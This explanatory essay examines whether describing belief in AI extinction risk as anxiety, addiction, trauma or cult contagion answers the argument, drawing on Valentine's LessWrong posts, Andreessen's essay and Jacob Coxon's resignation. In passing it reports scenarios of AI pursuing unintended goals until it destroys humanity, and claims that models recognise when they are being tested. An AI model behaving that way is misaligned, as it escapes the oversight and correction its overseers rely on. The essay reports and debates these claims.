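# Calling AI Risk Belief a Psychological Problem: Fair Observation or Evasion of the Argument

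## What is being said when AI risk belief is called a disorder

AI risk belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some critics pathologize this belief, describing it as a symptom of illness, disorder or unhealthy group dynamics. They may mean only that a worried person is anxious, which a friend or doctor who shares the worry could also say. Or they may mean that the worry is false because the person is anxious, which is a claim about AI supported only by the person's anxiety.

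Opponents of AI risk belief disagree about whether to call it a psychological problem. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* rejects the fear of extinction but grants that extreme worry "is not a sign of being wrong", and turns instead to what language models can and cannot do. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational and the recent public conversation about it absurd. By contrast, an essay on a discussion forum, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, concludes that extreme fears of AI may reveal more about human psychology than about AI. The dispute grew much louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, set off a worldwide argument. Critics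 often call believers "doomers", a hostile word that many believers now use for themselves, as The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) observes.

### The argument a critic would have to answer

The argument for AI risk belief begins with companies' attempts to build AI that exceeds human ability in fields such as science, engineering, persuasion and planning. Such a system could take over the design of its successors, each more capable than the last, in a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Its developers might mistakenly give it goals that leave out human welfare. The system could then destroy people or use up what they need to live while pursuing those goals, and people could not stop it because it would plan better than they did. It could do this without hating anyone, and *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, compares humanity to an ant hill on a building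 site. Its author doubts the argument, as does O'Connell (2026), who says in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that he never accepted the reasoning, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A critic answering this argument has to deny one of its steps or show that the conclusion does not follow. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tries to do this in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He objects that every forecast of extinction depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and manipulation of the climate, and found that anyone trying to cause human extinction by these means would have to overcome significant constraints, though they could not rule it out.

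The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes an earlier step in the argument. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines, because any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has outdone the one before, and cites research in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The finding does not show where the improvement will stop, and Alexander accepts that it will level off somewhere. He is also openly angry with Pinker over what he regards as personal attacks, but he expresses this only after answering the arguments.

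### Five claims in the same words

Someone who calls AI risk belief a disorder may be making any of five claims. The first four are about people. The fifth, that the feared thing is not real, is a conclusion a hearer may draw from the other four, but it does not follow from any of them. For each of the four, one case where the claim is true and the feared thing is real is enough to show this.

| Claim | What the speaker asserts | A case where the claim holds and the belief is true |
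|---|---|---|
| Distress claim | The believer is distressed | A woman waiting for a biopsy result cannot sleep, and the tumour is malignant |
| Cause claim | Distress produced the belief | A man's anxiety makes him think he left the gas on, and tonight he did |
| Harm claim | The belief, or talk about it, makes people ill | A correct diagnosis of a fatal disease leaves the patient depressed |
| Group claim | A group spreads the belief by social pressure | A pupil accepts that the earth orbits the sun because classmates would laugh at a denial |
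| Dismissal | Therefore the belief is false, or nobody need discuss it | |

The distress claim is the easiest to support. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reproduces messages from the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. One member reported trouble sleeping, eating and focusing, and another described "months of grief". A critic of the movement selected these messages and conceded that the warnings did not affect every member in the same way, so the messages are weak evidence of how common such distress is. They also don't show whether the belief made these members anxious, since people who were already anxious could have taken up the belief and written the same messages. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* asserts causes in both directions, claiming that psychological predisposition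 draws people to the belief and that dwelling on it makes it seem more certain to them.

Some people who take the danger seriously also say that believing in it can do harm. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, a post written for people who work on the problem, describes Alex, an engineer at a company that fights ageing. Alex expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) either to destroy humanity or to cure ageing without his help. He quits his job and wonders whether to keep flossing his teeth. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, hears from people who have stopped saving for retirement because they expect AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years, and from others who have stopped because they expect paradise by then. The second group's reasons suggest that some of the damage comes from certainty that a total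 change is near, whether or not it is a catastrophe.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is more careful in the same article than his phrase "apocalyptic cults" suggests. He accepts that nobody should dismiss a risk because it causes fear, since fear can focus people on finding solutions. He complains that people come to think catastrophe is inevitable and give up. AI risk belief as defined above does not include that thought, since a substantial chance of disaster still leaves a substantial chance of avoiding it.

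Others argue that the harm reaches beyond the believers. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, holds that the companies' own warnings damage the mental health of tens of millions of people. He compares Anthropic's report on AI that builds itself to a carmaker publicising trucks that burst into flames. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, connects apocalyptic talk with political violence. She cites the man suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had earlier told interviewers that AI would probably end the human race. One suspect's case cannot show how often the belief leads to violence. Abrams does separate the question of harm from whether the belief is true, since she applies her claim to the rhetoric whether it is "hysterical or not".

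If the harm claim is right, it gives people a reason to choose their words with care. It also seems to support the second half of the dismissal ("nobody need discuss it") better than the first, but it justifies silence only if the danger is small, which believers deny. Whether a frightening warning is justified despite the harm it does depends on whether the danger exists. If the trucks really do catch fire, the public has more reason to complain about their sale than about the warning.

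The group claim has a strong version and a milder one, and neither requires anyone to be ill. Chollet makes the strong version, calling both the fearful and the utopian camps eschatological cults, meaning cults about the end of the world. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) makes the milder version, describing "audience capture", in which speakers drift towards whatever their followers reward.

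Few writers say outright that AI risk can be dismissed because belief in it has psychological causes. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* comes close when it presents AI doom as psychological projection, but it also gives other kinds of reasons, such as the poor record of earlier alarms about technology, and it accepts that certain AI dangers deserve serious attention. Showing that the dismissal does not follow is also a modest result, since a psychological explanation can be evidence against a belief without proving it false.

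### Clinical words, insults and charges of self-interest

Some writers mean the clinical words literally. The same forum essay likens the thinking of many believers to paranoid personality disorder and persecutory delusion, and associates other forms of the fear with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, schizophrenia and mania. Anyone who uses the words literally needs evidence about particular people. *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy* (Gilman, 2026) quotes a psychological definition of a disorder as a clinically significant disturbance of thinking, emotional regulation or behaviour that reflects a breakdown in mental functioning and causes severe distress or daily impairment. An unusual opinion about the future does not by itself meet that definition. A PauseAI member who cannot eat or sleep might, but someone would have to examine that member to find out.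 Gilman himself applies the definition metaphorically, to society's way of arguing about the future.

The essay's comparison with persecutory delusion is also weak because it concerns people who see AI as a malevolent force waiting to betray humanity, whereas believers have long argued that a machine could kill everyone without malice, as Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The label may suit some frightened individuals, but not the argument set out above.

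Other writers use the same vocabulary as an insult or a figure of speech rather than a diagnosis. Hamiel writes that Coxon has been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", but his objections don't depend on Coxon's mental health. He argues that recursive self-improvement lacks evidence, and that people who predict extinction rarely explain how it would happen. O'Connell is speaking figuratively when he says that rationalism taken to extremes could amount to "a kind of madness". Clarke uses a clinical word against the believers' opponents in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, which is about effective accelerationism, the movement for faster AI development.

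A charge of self-interest is about what someone stands to gain, not about their health. Richard Seymour makes this charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their work is. Despite its title, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng in The Batch, mostly lists incentives, including publicity, investors' money and regulations that burden competitors. Ng adds that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance carry the most weight.

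A critic can't easily accuse one person of both illness and self-interest, because a deluded person believes what he says and a salesman need not. In a post that Clarke quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen avoids this problem by describing the movement as an inner party that runs a "grift" and an outer party of young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. The two accusations also require different evidence. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon says he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. If so, he had little to gain from talking up the company's value, but that has no bearing on his state of mind.

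### Argument, belief and witness

How much a remark about someone's psychology matters depends on whether the hearer is judging an argument, a belief or a witness. An argument is as good as its premises and reasoning, and a reader can check a written argument without knowing who wrote it. Judging a belief means asking whether a particular person has good grounds for holding it. A person can hold a true belief on bad grounds; someone who fears AI only because of a film, for example, may turn out to be right by luck. A witness gives testimony, which hearers take as evidence without having checked the reasons behind it. Its value depends on the witness's knowledge, honesty and judgement.

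Many people encounter AI risk belief as testimony, often as a number. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A listener who hears only that figure has no argument to assess and has to decide how far to trust Hubinger. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that commentators seldom asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects more narrowly that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect the catastrophe to come, though it is willing to treat them as broadly honest. Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023),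 faults the community for a "bad epistemic habit" of adding one dubious assumption to another.

All three question the reliability of the people who give the warnings, and none requires a diagnosis. Severe anxiety or depression could also affect reliability if it distorted a person's probability estimates. A critic would have to show that it did, which would be a reason to give that person's estimates less weight but would not weaken any argument the person had written down.

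In practice, arguments and testimony overlap, because outsiders can learn some premises only from insiders. According to Mint, Coxon says that models which recognise when someone is testing them have become a routine part of advanced AI work. A reader without access to an AI laboratory has to take his word for that or look for a published result.

Some critics hold that fear of AI expresses the believer's distress. Others describe the movement as a cult or a contagion. Their opponents reply that a belief's origin has no bearing on its truth. They accuse the critics of the genetic fallacy (judging a belief by its source) or of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is wrong. A fourth group accepts this reply for arguments, but holds that a belief's origin can count against it if that origin would have produced the belief whether or not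 the danger was real.

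## The view that fear of AI expresses the believer's own distress

Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, makes the fullest case for this view, and he once lived by the fear himself. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on clear thinking and had split off from an institute that researched AI risk. He belonged to the rationalists, a community centred on the internet forum LessWrong, until he mostly left in late 2018. He recalls in his forum profile that by 2012 he had been trying to save the world for about a decade. In 2020 he realised that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug".

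Valentine has felt the fear himself, whereas most critics have to guess what it feels like. But he set out to explain the fear in many people, and he has direct knowledge only of his own.

### Fear as an addiction

Valentine's first account, in the LessWrong post *Here's the exit*, begins with a person who has an old pain, often emotional, that they find intolerable and that is unrelated to AI. They discover that thinking intensely about a frightening subject pushes the pain out of awareness, much as alcohol can numb a drinker's feelings of inadequacy. The relief doesn't last, because thinking about AI doesn't remove the cause of the pain. When the pain returns, the person goes back to the frightening thought, and each repetition strengthens the habit.

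In this account, the habit leads to the belief because the person mistakes whatever pain they still feel for fear of AI, and then treats that feeling, which has a private cause, as a sign of how serious the outside danger is. Without this step, the account would explain only why someone spends so much time on AI catastrophe, and people can think obsessively about a risk and still estimate it correctly.

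Valentine's remedy, which he calls getting sober, is to face the pain until the urge to escape it fades. He doesn't ask people to adopt the majority's opinion of AI afterwards, but he thinks there is basically no point in an affected person working on AI risk until they have dissolved the pattern or can reliably stop it from taking control. Until then, he argues, everything they do will partly serve to distract them from the pain.

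Some readers had seen something similar elsewhere. One described two acquaintances with spiralling fears about the environment who, in the reader's judgement, had ordinary anxiety or depression and found it easier to blame their misery on the planet's troubles than to see a doctor. The reader considered the environment a real problem, but not the cause of the acquaintances' suffering.

A commenter called gjm also found it plausible that buried pain drives some people's terror of AI, and would have welcomed a post that said so and helped readers work out whether this was true of them. But gjm objected that Valentine had applied this explanation to everyone by telling anyone stressed about AI risk that they were "hallucinating". Other readers offered themselves as counterexamples. One said their inner experience was "not even a little" like the description, but they still thought AI was likely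 to wipe out humanity. Another felt a calm sadness about the prospect and worried about not being frightened enough.

A reply in the discussion told such readers that the post wasn't meant for them. This defends the account by limiting it to some believers. If people can come to believe in AI risk without the addiction, a critic who wants to use the addiction against a particular believer has to show that this believer has it. One reader asked for a way to do so, such as a dozen signs (a faster heartbeat at the thought of AI, for instance) that people could check for in themselves and count across the community. Another set up a poll asking whether readers recognised the experience.

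Without such signs, the account can be defended against any objection, because a believer's disagreement can count as another symptom. One hostile reader argued that a Red Sox fan also suffers over something he could stop caring about, so by the same reasoning he is addicted to suffering and needs to get sober. This doesn't refute Valentine, since a charge that could be made against almost anyone can still be true of some people. But it does mean that the story's easy fit with believers in AI risk is no evidence that it is true of them.

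The most serious challenge to Valentine's view came from a reader who fit his description. This reader said the advice would once have been tremendously good for their wellbeing and their work, but still thought AI might kill everyone. If fear had sustained the belief, losing the fear should have weakened it. This is one person's report, and a belief can outlast its cause. But if Valentine's account is right, people who have recovered should be the most likely to lose the belief.

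Richard Ngo agreed that deep fear often leads to bad decisions and that many rationalists would benefit from noticing it, but he objected on practical grounds to the choice between getting sober and staying drunk. He argued that people have done nearly all good and important work while still coming to terms with their emotions. Valentine replied that he meant one specific pattern, not every old wound, and that he thought the fear fueled an illusion but had never called the fear itself one.

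### The crying infant and the fear of death

Valentine's second post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, dates from mid-2025 and is more tentative. It asks readers to suppose that many very clever people suffered some distress before they could speak, perhaps because nobody held them. An infant that young has no notion of a person, an object or the passage of time, so it can't remember the pain as something that happened to it. The pain instead affects its whole sense of what reality is like. The adult then builds a powerful intellect on top of that early pain. They still need someone to hold them, but can express this only by making the world look horrifying and using their intellect to convince other people of the horror.

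When many such people meet, they confirm to each other that the situation is terrible, which feels a little like getting an answer. But nobody gets any comfort, so everyone has to cry louder, and the group's picture of the future grows darker. None of them can easily see this happening, because the pain shaped the faculties they would use to notice it.

As evidence, Valentine describes rationalist parties of the 2010s, where conversation routinely drifted to infinite torture and to Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance from random matter. Nobody could do anything about being a Boltzmann brain, so practical concern doesn't explain the interest. The parties are fair evidence that some rationalists had a taste for horror, but much weaker evidence of trauma in infancy, since plenty of philosophy students and readers of ghost stories share that taste.

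Valentine also recounts a retreat in about 2015 where he was explaining that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't understand all of it, but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine began to cry. He left feeling better, but no more effective at making AI safe. The facilitator had correctly seen that Valentine was upset without needing to judge his argument.

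Valentine's father had a simpler theory, that people know they will die but can't bear to face it, so the suppressed fear distorts their picture of the world. In his view, they inflate a plausible concern into the end of everything, and then care more that the problem is existential than that anyone solves it. Valentine's parents remembered warnings from their youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation. They saw later alarms about the millennium computer bug, climate change and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012 as more of the same. Valentine has come to doubt that mortality explains it all, but thinks his father was partly right.

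At least one reader of *Here's the exit* had a similar experience. In their teens and twenties they dreaded nuclear war and environmental collapse, and they later traced the anxiety to their own fear of dying. But the theory doesn't easily distinguish real threats from imaginary ones. Valentine's parents were as unconcerned about climate change as about the Mayan calendar apocalypse, though only the Mayan apocalypse was imaginary. The theory also requires fear of AI and fear of dying to be more separate than they are, because someone who expects AI to kill them is afraid of dying and doesn't need to project that fear onto anything.

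Valentine concedes that the concern about AI is real and has "some sound logic" behind it. He isn't sure that trauma has anything to do with what happens on LessWrong, and admits that if it doesn't, believers might find this hard to prove. He says that anyone confident in their own view of AI can sensibly set his account aside as a hard-to-falsify distraction. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that AI risk is all psychological projection at close to zero.

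Valentine's remaining complaint is that believers use the reality of the danger to avoid talking about their distress. When someone brings up their distress, they answer that the danger is real, as though that settled the question of their distress too. This inference is as bad as that of the critic who notices the distress and concludes that the danger is imaginary. He also suspects that a person in this state will choose their words about AI for effect instead of accuracy, which would matter to anyone relying on their testimony.

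One reader found it implausible that childhood trauma could distort many accomplished researchers' judgement about AI while leaving it sound on other questions, where they had visibly succeeded. This is a good objection, but Valentine could reply that experiments and colleagues correct scientists' mistakes in most research and do much less to correct forecasts about machines that don't exist yet. A distortion could therefore survive in those forecasts when it would soon be noticed elsewhere.

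Another reader asked why anyone should suspect trauma in particular. If a stranger to LessWrong had made the same forecasts and been wrong, nobody would start by asking about the stranger's childhood. Valentine answered that he had noticed a pattern that looked relevant and was only proposing to check it. He added that he wasn't attached to the trauma explanation, but it was the best-developed mechanism he knew of. That is a reasonable defence of investigating the idea, but not a reason to believe it before the results are in.

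### Diagnoses and a believer's self-doubt

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* is less cautious and links different diagnoses to different kinds of believer. It argues that people who need control or tolerate uncertainty badly are especially prone to fear an autonomous intelligence. According to the essay, obsessive and anxious people fixate on the worst outcome and, in extreme cases, read AI news compulsively or hoard supplies. It likens the expectation of a godlike machine to schizotypal personality disorder, a condition marked by unusual beliefs, and some believers' view of themselves as prophets to the grandiosity of mania.

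The essay offers no survey, clinical record or individual case as evidence. It also treats considering a worst case as a sign of anxiety. Anxious people may well dwell on worst cases, but other people consider them too, including insurers, whose work requires it. The essay attributes the fears of believers with no disorder to a general pessimism about civilisation, so it is hard to think of a believer its explanation wouldn't cover. Valentine at least asks how somebody could find out whether he is wrong.

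Its advice is gentler than its diagnoses. It suggests limiting worry about AI to a scheduled 15 to 30 minutes a day, so that people can still think productively about the risks. That could help an anxious person whether or not AI is dangerous.

People who believe in AI risk sometimes suspect that their fear comes from their own distress. In the comments on *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), a LessWrong post, one of them admitted fearing that "this is all just a form of group mental illness". The commenter gave some weight to the idea that sad childhood memories had taught them to distrust reassuring stories about powerful actors, and that a group of similar people was now reinforcing one another's gloomy predictions.

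The same commenter then reported that the calmer and more grounded they felt, the more they thought that acknowledging AI risk was the healthiest thing they did. This counts against the view, because if distress were producing the belief from day to day, the belief should weaken on calm days. Like the recovered reader of *Here's the exit*, this person found that it didn't. Neither report rules out that distress started the belief years ago and that habit or friends have kept it going since.

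Somebody replied that a rule of thumb in mental health circles is to ask whether a train of thought interferes with a person's enjoyment of life. People can use this rule to decide when to take a break, but not to judge whether they are right. The person replying recognised this by recommending a break "even if AI is going to destroy the world".

Another participant thought this advice overlooked a moral source of the misery. Many rationalists are utilitarians, who believe they should do whatever produces the most total happiness. If a vast number of future lives depends on making AI safe, an evening off can feel selfish. The distress then follows from the belief. Anna Salamon, another founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, described the same order in a passage that a reader quoted under *Here's the exit*. She had talked with a few hundred people as they came to take such scenarios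 seriously, and guessed that the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer buy a hot cocoa without wondering whether it meant they didn't care.

### The test set for January 2028

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today" (mid-2025), the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He wanted a check that believers couldn't keep putting off. He compares it to a stop-loss order, in which investors arrange in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, because they may not want to sell when the time comes.

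He chose the date because by then events would largely have confirmed or contradicted *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. He worried that events would contradict it and nothing would change. People would say that artificial general intelligence was a little further off than they had thought but still just around the corner. A friend of his compared this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

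He admitted that he couldn't define "basically like it does today", which makes his suspicion hard to test. He also expected the situation to look "ever more dire" by 2028. Growing alarm therefore wouldn't show that he was wrong, since a Shepard tone also seems to keep rising. A test would have to show whether events are causing the alarm or the alarm is sustaining itself.

Oliver Habryka thought 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew with reasonably short forecasts considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and he estimated that a 2028 deadline made no sense for about 80 percent of the forecasts people had registered. Most of these forecasters didn't expect anything terrible to happen by 2028, so they would learn little if nothing did. Valentine said he hadn't known this and that almost everything he heard was about the next few years.

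Reaching 2028 without transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, would be only weak evidence that the fear came from distress. One reader took the short forecasts to mean roughly a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that this forecast is accurate or that the whole prospect is a product of distress and nothing of the kind is near. The chance of reaching 2028 without transformative AI is 90 percent in the first case and about 100 percent in the second. That outcome is therefore about 1.1 times as likely under the distress hypothesis, so it would raise the observer's confidence in that hypothesis from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

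The test would count more against Kokotajlo's forecast. He said in the same discussion that he now saw a 50 percent chance of such a system by the end of 2028. If that year ended without one, the same observer would move from 50 percent to about 67 percent. Kokotajlo also said that his expected date had moved later by about a year over the previous year. Valentine could point to this as the slippage he predicted. But an honest forecaster also moves dates as evidence comes in, and Kokotajlo said his forecasts had not lengthened between 2020 and 2024.

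Another reader had changed their mind over a longer period. In the mid-2000s they expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, between 2035 and 2045. By about 2018 they had moved away from that forecast because nothing like the later chatbots existed, and they returned to it when such systems appeared. This differs from a Shepard tone, which seems to rise without pause. The account relies on one person's memory, but dated forecasts that other people had written down could show the same thing more reliably.

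A later date wouldn't solve the deeper problem that the test measures when powerful AI arrives. One reader pointed out that an unchanged world in 2028 would be evidence that powerful AI will take longer to arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. Valentine replied that he was asking what people should expect to see if distress, rather than an accurate view of the situation, were driving the focus on doom. Forecasts that kept proving too early would be one sign, but he called it slow and noisy. He also feared that waiting another decade for a result would be another way to avoid looking.

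One reader thought the community's talk about dates already provided some evidence. The date of the catastrophe matters enormously to someone gripped by a story of doom but much less to someone planning how to prevent it, so a community that discusses dates more than their practical use warrants is probably responding to emotion. Habryka had offered a different reason for the attention to early dates: if the danger is close, people have to act now. Someone answered that the attention frightening forecasts get is unlikely to match, even roughly, the attention they deserve. That seems right, and it is a reason to adjust how much people discuss early dates, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

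By October 2026 about half of Valentine's waiting period had passed, and the situation felt different to many people than it had in mid-2025. The argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation was a month old. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* says that something momentous happened within three months, that large-scale AI-driven catastrophes are now possible, and that the worst threats the group predicted "are here". Valentine's condition, read literally, now looks unlikely to be met.

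That is weak evidence against his explanation, which predicts messages like PauseAI's whether or not the danger has grown. Better evidence would be events that a calm outsider could confirm, such as an AI system acting without permission or harming someone, or a company giving up income by halting its own work. Such events would give the alarm a cause outside the believers' minds, but they wouldn't show that the believers are free of old pain or that extinction is likely.

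Valentine also gave a reason for calming down that doesn't depend on the test. He argued that fear helps people in a burning house, because they need to get out at once, but in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves them exhausted as well as trapped. Several readers agreed and asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to act on this. One thought that working frantically now and relaxing later was exactly backwards, since effort would matter most as the danger came closer. Valentine agreed, and said he hadn't thought that calming down now was a real option.

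## The view that the movement is a cult or a contagion

Valentine looked for the source of the fear in each believer's past, while other critics look for it in believers' social circles. They argue that a psychologically healthy person can still hold the belief for a bad reason, because friends, colleagues or a crowd online hold it. Calling one frightened researcher anxious does not explain why so many others agree with him, but social influence could. If believers took the belief from one another, a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than the handful who started.

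The words "cult" and "contagion" suggest different explanations for why people believe in AI risk. Members of a cult spend most of their time with one another, seldom hear outsiders' objections, and risk losing friends or a livelihood if they voice doubts. Contagion requires only that people hear a claim so often, from others who have merely heard it too, that it starts to seem obvious. A critic who calls the movement a cult therefore needs evidence of isolation and pressure, while one who calls it a contagion needs evidence that people took up the belief without weighing the reasons for it.

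### Marc Andreessen's apocalypse cult

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later an investment firm, made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published that June on his firm's website, a16z. He calls the alarm about AI a moral panic, "a social contagion," and says every important technology since electric lighting has set off a similar one. He also says that AI risk has "developed into a cult" and compares it with other Californian cults, including Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family. In his view, the most extreme believers have no secret knowledge that would justify their extremism and have whipped themselves into a frenzy.

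To show that this is a cult, Andreessen copies a definition of millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden and total change in the world, and inserts references to AI in brackets. The definition fits only loosely. He writes "AI bans" both for the dramatic event that believers demand and for the purified world that is supposed to follow it, though a ban would leave people in much the same world as before. Believers in the definition also expect a reward afterwards, whereas someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects to die too. Andreessen gets round this by suggesting that the reward might be an acknowledgement that they were right. The definition's opening words, about a coming transformation that will change all things, suit his own essay at least as well, since he expects AI to help people cure all diseases and travel between the stars.

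*VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) puts the essay's length at about 7,000 words. Fewer than 200 of those words answer the argument that AI could kill everyone, and the passage about cults is about twice as long. Most of the rest is about the benefits of AI and other worries about it, such as unemployment and inequality.

Andreessen gives two answers in those 200 words. The first is that AI is not alive and did not evolve a drive to survive, so it has no goals and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. This answers someone who fears that a machine will wake up and turn on its makers. But the argument for AI risk requires only a system that works effectively towards some result, and a chess program works towards checkmate without being alive. His second answer is that the belief is unscientific because nobody has said what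 would falsify it. This objection is better, and close to Vermeer's. Nobody could survive to confirm a forecast of extinction, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead to it, including whether AI systems pursue ends that their developers didn't intend.

He does put these answers before the charge of cultishness. He says that impugning people's motives isn't enough, promises to consider their arguments on the merits, and only then calls their position so extreme that he will question their motives, which he normally wouldn't do. But near the start he describes the public conversation as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia", before giving any reason to think the fear is mistaken. He also concedes that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern, so his diagnosis, even if correct, doesn't settle whether this concern is legitimate. A few weeks later, as Shin reports, he compared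 the alarm to the Salem witch trials and complained that frightened people had never tried to make the positive case for AI.

Some replies to Andreessen came from people who share much of his outlook. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* accuses him of psychoanalysing worried people instead of addressing the issue, and treats his remark that AI isn't alive as his only comment on it. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay and published it, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but writes that shouting about a cult doesn't answer the question. Both overlook Andreessen's objection about testing. Jacobs makes a stronger point when he notes that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion, then insists a few pages later that AI is only mathematics and can't want anything. If "compassion" is shorthand for how the tutor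 will behave, believers in AI risk can use "goals" the same way.

### Cults of despair and an evil god

Yann LeCun and François Chollet used the word "cult" after seeing the distressed messages from PauseAI's forum. Unlike Andreessen, LeCun concedes that causing fear is no reason to dismiss a risk. He leaves open whether the danger is real and limits this complaint to what the fear does to people. He also objects on political grounds. According to The Decoder, he says that "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" fund a small number of radicals who have great influence over policymakers, which has made it necessary to oppose them. A well-funded lobby may deserve opposition, but its funding doesn't show that its beliefs are false. In that article, he comes closest to answering the argument when he expresses confidence that investment and innovation could produce technical solutions.

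After making the charge, Chollet does answer the argument. He says that AI lacks intelligence and generality, and that people will still need a pension even if systems become more general. He was describing the AI of his day, so he or someone else has to make the case again as the systems change. He applies the word "cult" equally to people who expect paradise, so he at least doesn't exempt his own side when he calls expectations of a transformed world irrational.

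Neither man shows that PauseAI punishes doubt or keeps its members away from other opinions. In one of the messages, a member reminded the others that "all we have is expert opinions" and that experts are often wrong, which suggests the opposite. One message can't establish how the group treats dissent, but it is relevant to the charge, unlike messages about sleepless nights.

A columnist for Blaze Media takes the religious comparison literally and calls the belief "The Evil God Delusion". Unusually, the columnist fairly summarizes the reasoning of people who believe in AI risk before attacking it. The columnist replies on theological grounds that no evil god exists or can exist, even if people try to build one. This may persuade a reader who shares the columnist's faith that AI won't be a god. But people who believe in AI risk fear a machine, and the columnist accepts that free will allows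 people to destroy themselves.

### What Jacob Coxon said and who agreed with him

Critics had a new occasion to talk about contagion on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

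Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* quotes most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, saying that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private. In his account, many people at OpenAI carried on because they had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

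Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but never called it fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He did not share the attitude LeCun had objected to, that disaster was inevitable. He was optimistic that the American companies could agree to slow down, though he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

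Coxon's posts contain little argument that AI would kill people. He asserts that future systems will be able to hack anything and acquire real power, points to recent progress, and otherwise reports what his colleagues think. He was therefore asking readers to trust him, and it was reasonable for critics to ask where he and his supporters got their views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, though he considered the risk from present models low. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed the account. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI,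 put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

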